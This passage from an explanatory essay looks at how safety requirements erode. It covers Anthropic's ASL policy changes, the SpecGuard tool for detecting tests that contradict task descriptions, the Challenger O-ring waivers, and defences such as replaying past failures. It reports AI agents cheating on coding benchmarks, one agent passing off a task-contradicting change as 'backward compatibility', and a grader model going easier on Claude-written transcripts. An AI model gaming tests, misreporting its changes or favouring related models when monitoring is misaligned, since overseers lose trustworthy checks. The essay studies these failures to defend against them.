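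Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 a precaution, because it hadn't established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards but couldn't rule it out. It added that acting early let it develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them. These are good reasons to adopt the standard early, but they apply equally well to the version with the narrower exception.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the May 2025 policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson explained the change by calling the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointing to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels work. The newer policy listed capabilities that would require ASL-4, so Anthropic could still check whether Opus 4 had them.

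Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out the need for it. If its defences against insiders weren't ready, the old wording would have put it in breach. None of this proves that Anthropic relaxed the rule on insiders because it couldn't meet it, and outsiders couldn't easily find out, because the same company wrote the rule, changed it and judged whether it complied.

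### What reviewers and monitors miss

The programmers described earlier accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. Automated reviewers have similar trouble with complicated work. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to review records of agents that had cheated. The models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. In one case, a model accepted an agent's justification of its change as "backward compatibility", even though the change contradicted the task.

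*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tries to find the contradiction before any agent starts work. One language model reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in the formal language Lean. A second translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the specification to the translated tests. Lean then checks a proof that any program matching the specification must fail a test. For example, one task says that years must have four digits, so year 1 is "0001", but the altered test requires "001".

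On 349 altered SWE-bench tasks, SpecGuard had these results with four models:

| Model | Conflicts detected | Conflicts proved | Sound tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 3.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 12.0% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly cleared 8.1 percent of the altered tasks and gave no verdict on 34.9 percent. The same model acting as an ordinary judge wrongly cleared 39.8 percent. Holding back every task that SpecGuard did not clear would stop about 92 percent of the altered tasks, but also about 24 percent of the sound ones.

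The proofs depend on faithful translations, and an expert who examined 60 proved conflicts judged that 52 represented the task properly. Giving the second model both the original and the altered tests raised the share of conflicts that GPT-5.6 Sol could prove from 51.1 to 67.0 percent. This is encouraging for teams revising specifications, because they normally have the old version.

SpecGuard checks for tests that contradict the description, so it can miss a test that has only been weakened. If the description gives a robot 3 seconds to stop and the test allows 8, a robot that stops in 2 seconds satisfies both, so SpecGuard finds no contradiction. A distinguishing trace would reveal the change. For example, a robot that stops in 5 seconds passes the test but violates the description. SpecGuard also assumes the description is correct, so it offers no protection if someone rewrites the description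 instead.

### The O-rings of the space shuttle

The Challenger accident shows how a requirement can gradually weaken in an organisation with expert staff and formal reviews. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers did not expect the gas to erode the rings at all. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found a ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches.

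The shuttle had come home safely, so they began to work out how much erosion they could accept. By 1984 they had calculated that it would not exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. They concluded that erosion need not delay further launches. In April 1985 a ring in one of the nozzle joints eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and gas damaged the backup ring behind it.

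NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle launched the next morning at 36 degrees. A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

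The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers (1986) concluded that the waivers had compromised safety and that no procedure had ensured that all levels of management considered them. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette because each safe return became an argument for lowering the standard. He considered erosion a sign that something was wrong, not evidence of safety.

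The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that managers mostly followed the rules, and that each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. If Vaughan is right, requirements can drift even when nobody is trying to make a system pass. It is enough for engineers to treat what the system has survived as evidence of what is acceptable, which is the same mistake as adopting a mined specification as a safety requirement.

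### When refusing to weaken is unsafe

A ban on weakening requirements could also cause accidents. Suppose the one-second braking limit stays in force after new tyres have made it unnecessary. If the monitor reports 200 violations a week and only two are dangerous, staff may soon stop checking them. If each violation triggers an automatic stop instead, the car will halt in traffic 200 times a week, and other cars may hit it.

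An impossible requirement also encourages cheating. The agents in ImpossibleBench had no honest way to pass, and correcting the test would have removed the incentive to cheat. Such tests also occur outside experiments. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 from recent software projects on GitHub, where people had reported that a test was wrong. A team that refused to relax any test would have kept all of them. SpecGuard detected a conflict in nine of the 22 and proved eight of those conflicts.

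Strict rules are also easier to adopt if people can relax them later. Anthropic applied ASL-3 before it knew that Opus 4 needed it, and an irreversible commitment would have given the company a reason to wait. Sometimes it's impossible to keep every requirement, as in the mine where high water and methane occur together.

One way to judge a change to a requirement is to ask whether the reason for it would still apply if the system had passed. New tyres make the one-second limit unnecessary even for a car that already meets it by braking in 0.9 seconds. But nobody would have calculated an acceptable depth of erosion if the O-rings had come back undamaged.

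### Six defences and how they fail

Having different people propose and approve a revision removes the most direct conflict of interest, but it fails if the approver wants the same outcome as the proposer. NASA could have questioned Thiokol's readiness to launch, but on the last night it questioned the advice to wait. Related AI models may not be independent either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Limiting the information given to each participant also helps. SpecGuard's first model, for example, can't copy a faulty test because it isn't shown the test.

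To replay old counterexamples, the team runs the proposed rule on every recorded trace that broke the current one. A weaker rule will often accept some of these traces. Each one it accepts is an incident the team has decided to excuse, and somebody should have to explain why. Replay misses anything that nobody recorded. A system tuned to a fixed set of old failures may also do well on those and badly on new combinations, as in SpecBench, so the team should hide some cases from the developers.

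Fixing the criteria before the results came in would have prevented engineers from basing an erosion limit on erosion they had already seen. But criteria set in advance may still be wrong, and they help only if someone acts when they aren't met. The 0.171 inches of erosion on one ring exceeded a maximum that engineers had calculated beforehand, and the flights continued.

If weakening a requirement takes more evidence than strengthening it, unclear evidence is not enough to weaken it. Before Challenger's last flight, the burden of proof was reversed. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, testified that the company had felt it had to prove the boosters were not ready.

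This defence is difficult to apply because it can be hard to tell whether a revision weakens or strengthens a specification. A revision may loosen one limit and tighten another, and a stronger assumption weakens the specification even though it sounds strict. Strengthening can also do harm. For example, a car that must brake for anything resembling a pedestrian will sometimes stop suddenly in front of a lorry. Both weakening and strengthening should therefore require some evidence.

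Expiry dates stop a temporary exception from becoming permanent by default. But NASA managers kept issuing new launch waivers, each covering only one flight. An expiry date works better if renewal is harder than the first approval, for example if it requires new evidence and a more senior signature.

A public version history lets outsiders see what changed. Because Anthropic publishes its policy, readers could compare the old and new wording about insiders. They still couldn't determine whether the company had met the old standard, and the comparison came too late to influence the decision. A history of the text also doesn't show whether a term was redefined or a test made easier.

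Replay is probably the most useful of the six because it lets people discuss particular incidents instead of arguing about a number. It requires an independent approver to judge those incidents and a record to check that none are missing.

### The defences on an icy road

Retraining the network was one of four possible responses to the problem of the car that detects pedestrians at 35 metres but needs 45.7 metres to stop on ice. Retraining weakens no requirement, but a team in a hurry might make the test too easy, for example by choosing pictures of people in bright coats at noon. The team should choose the test pictures and the pass mark before training begins, and keep the pictures from whoever trains the network. It should also replay cases that the old network handled correctly, because retraining can make the network fail on them.

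Capping the speed at about 13 m/s makes a detection distance of 35 metres safe. But passengers will complain about slow cars, and someone may lift the cap in spring and forget to restore it. The next winter, the car would drive at 15 m/s on ice with a requirement set for 13 m/s. The record should therefore state that the 35-metre requirement on icy roads is valid only while the cap is in force.

Excluding icy roads from the operational design domain sounds cautious, so reviewers could easily fail to apply the stricter evidence rule for weakenings. The exclusion also stops every past failure on ice from counting, because the specification no longer covers those traces. A replay of past traces should list these failures as excused, and the approver should then ask for evidence that the car can recognise icy roads. If the exclusion expires at the end of winter, the team will have to reconsider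 whether it is still necessary.

If the team lowers the requirement to 35 metres and changes nothing else, a single trace of a collision on ice is enough to reject the revision. But the team has to record or simulate that trace. If all its recordings come from the old city, where the roads were dry, the car stops in time in every one, so replaying them would reveal no problem. An approver who recalculated the stopping distance would find the danger without any recording. An expiry date would not help, because the car is dangerous from the first day.
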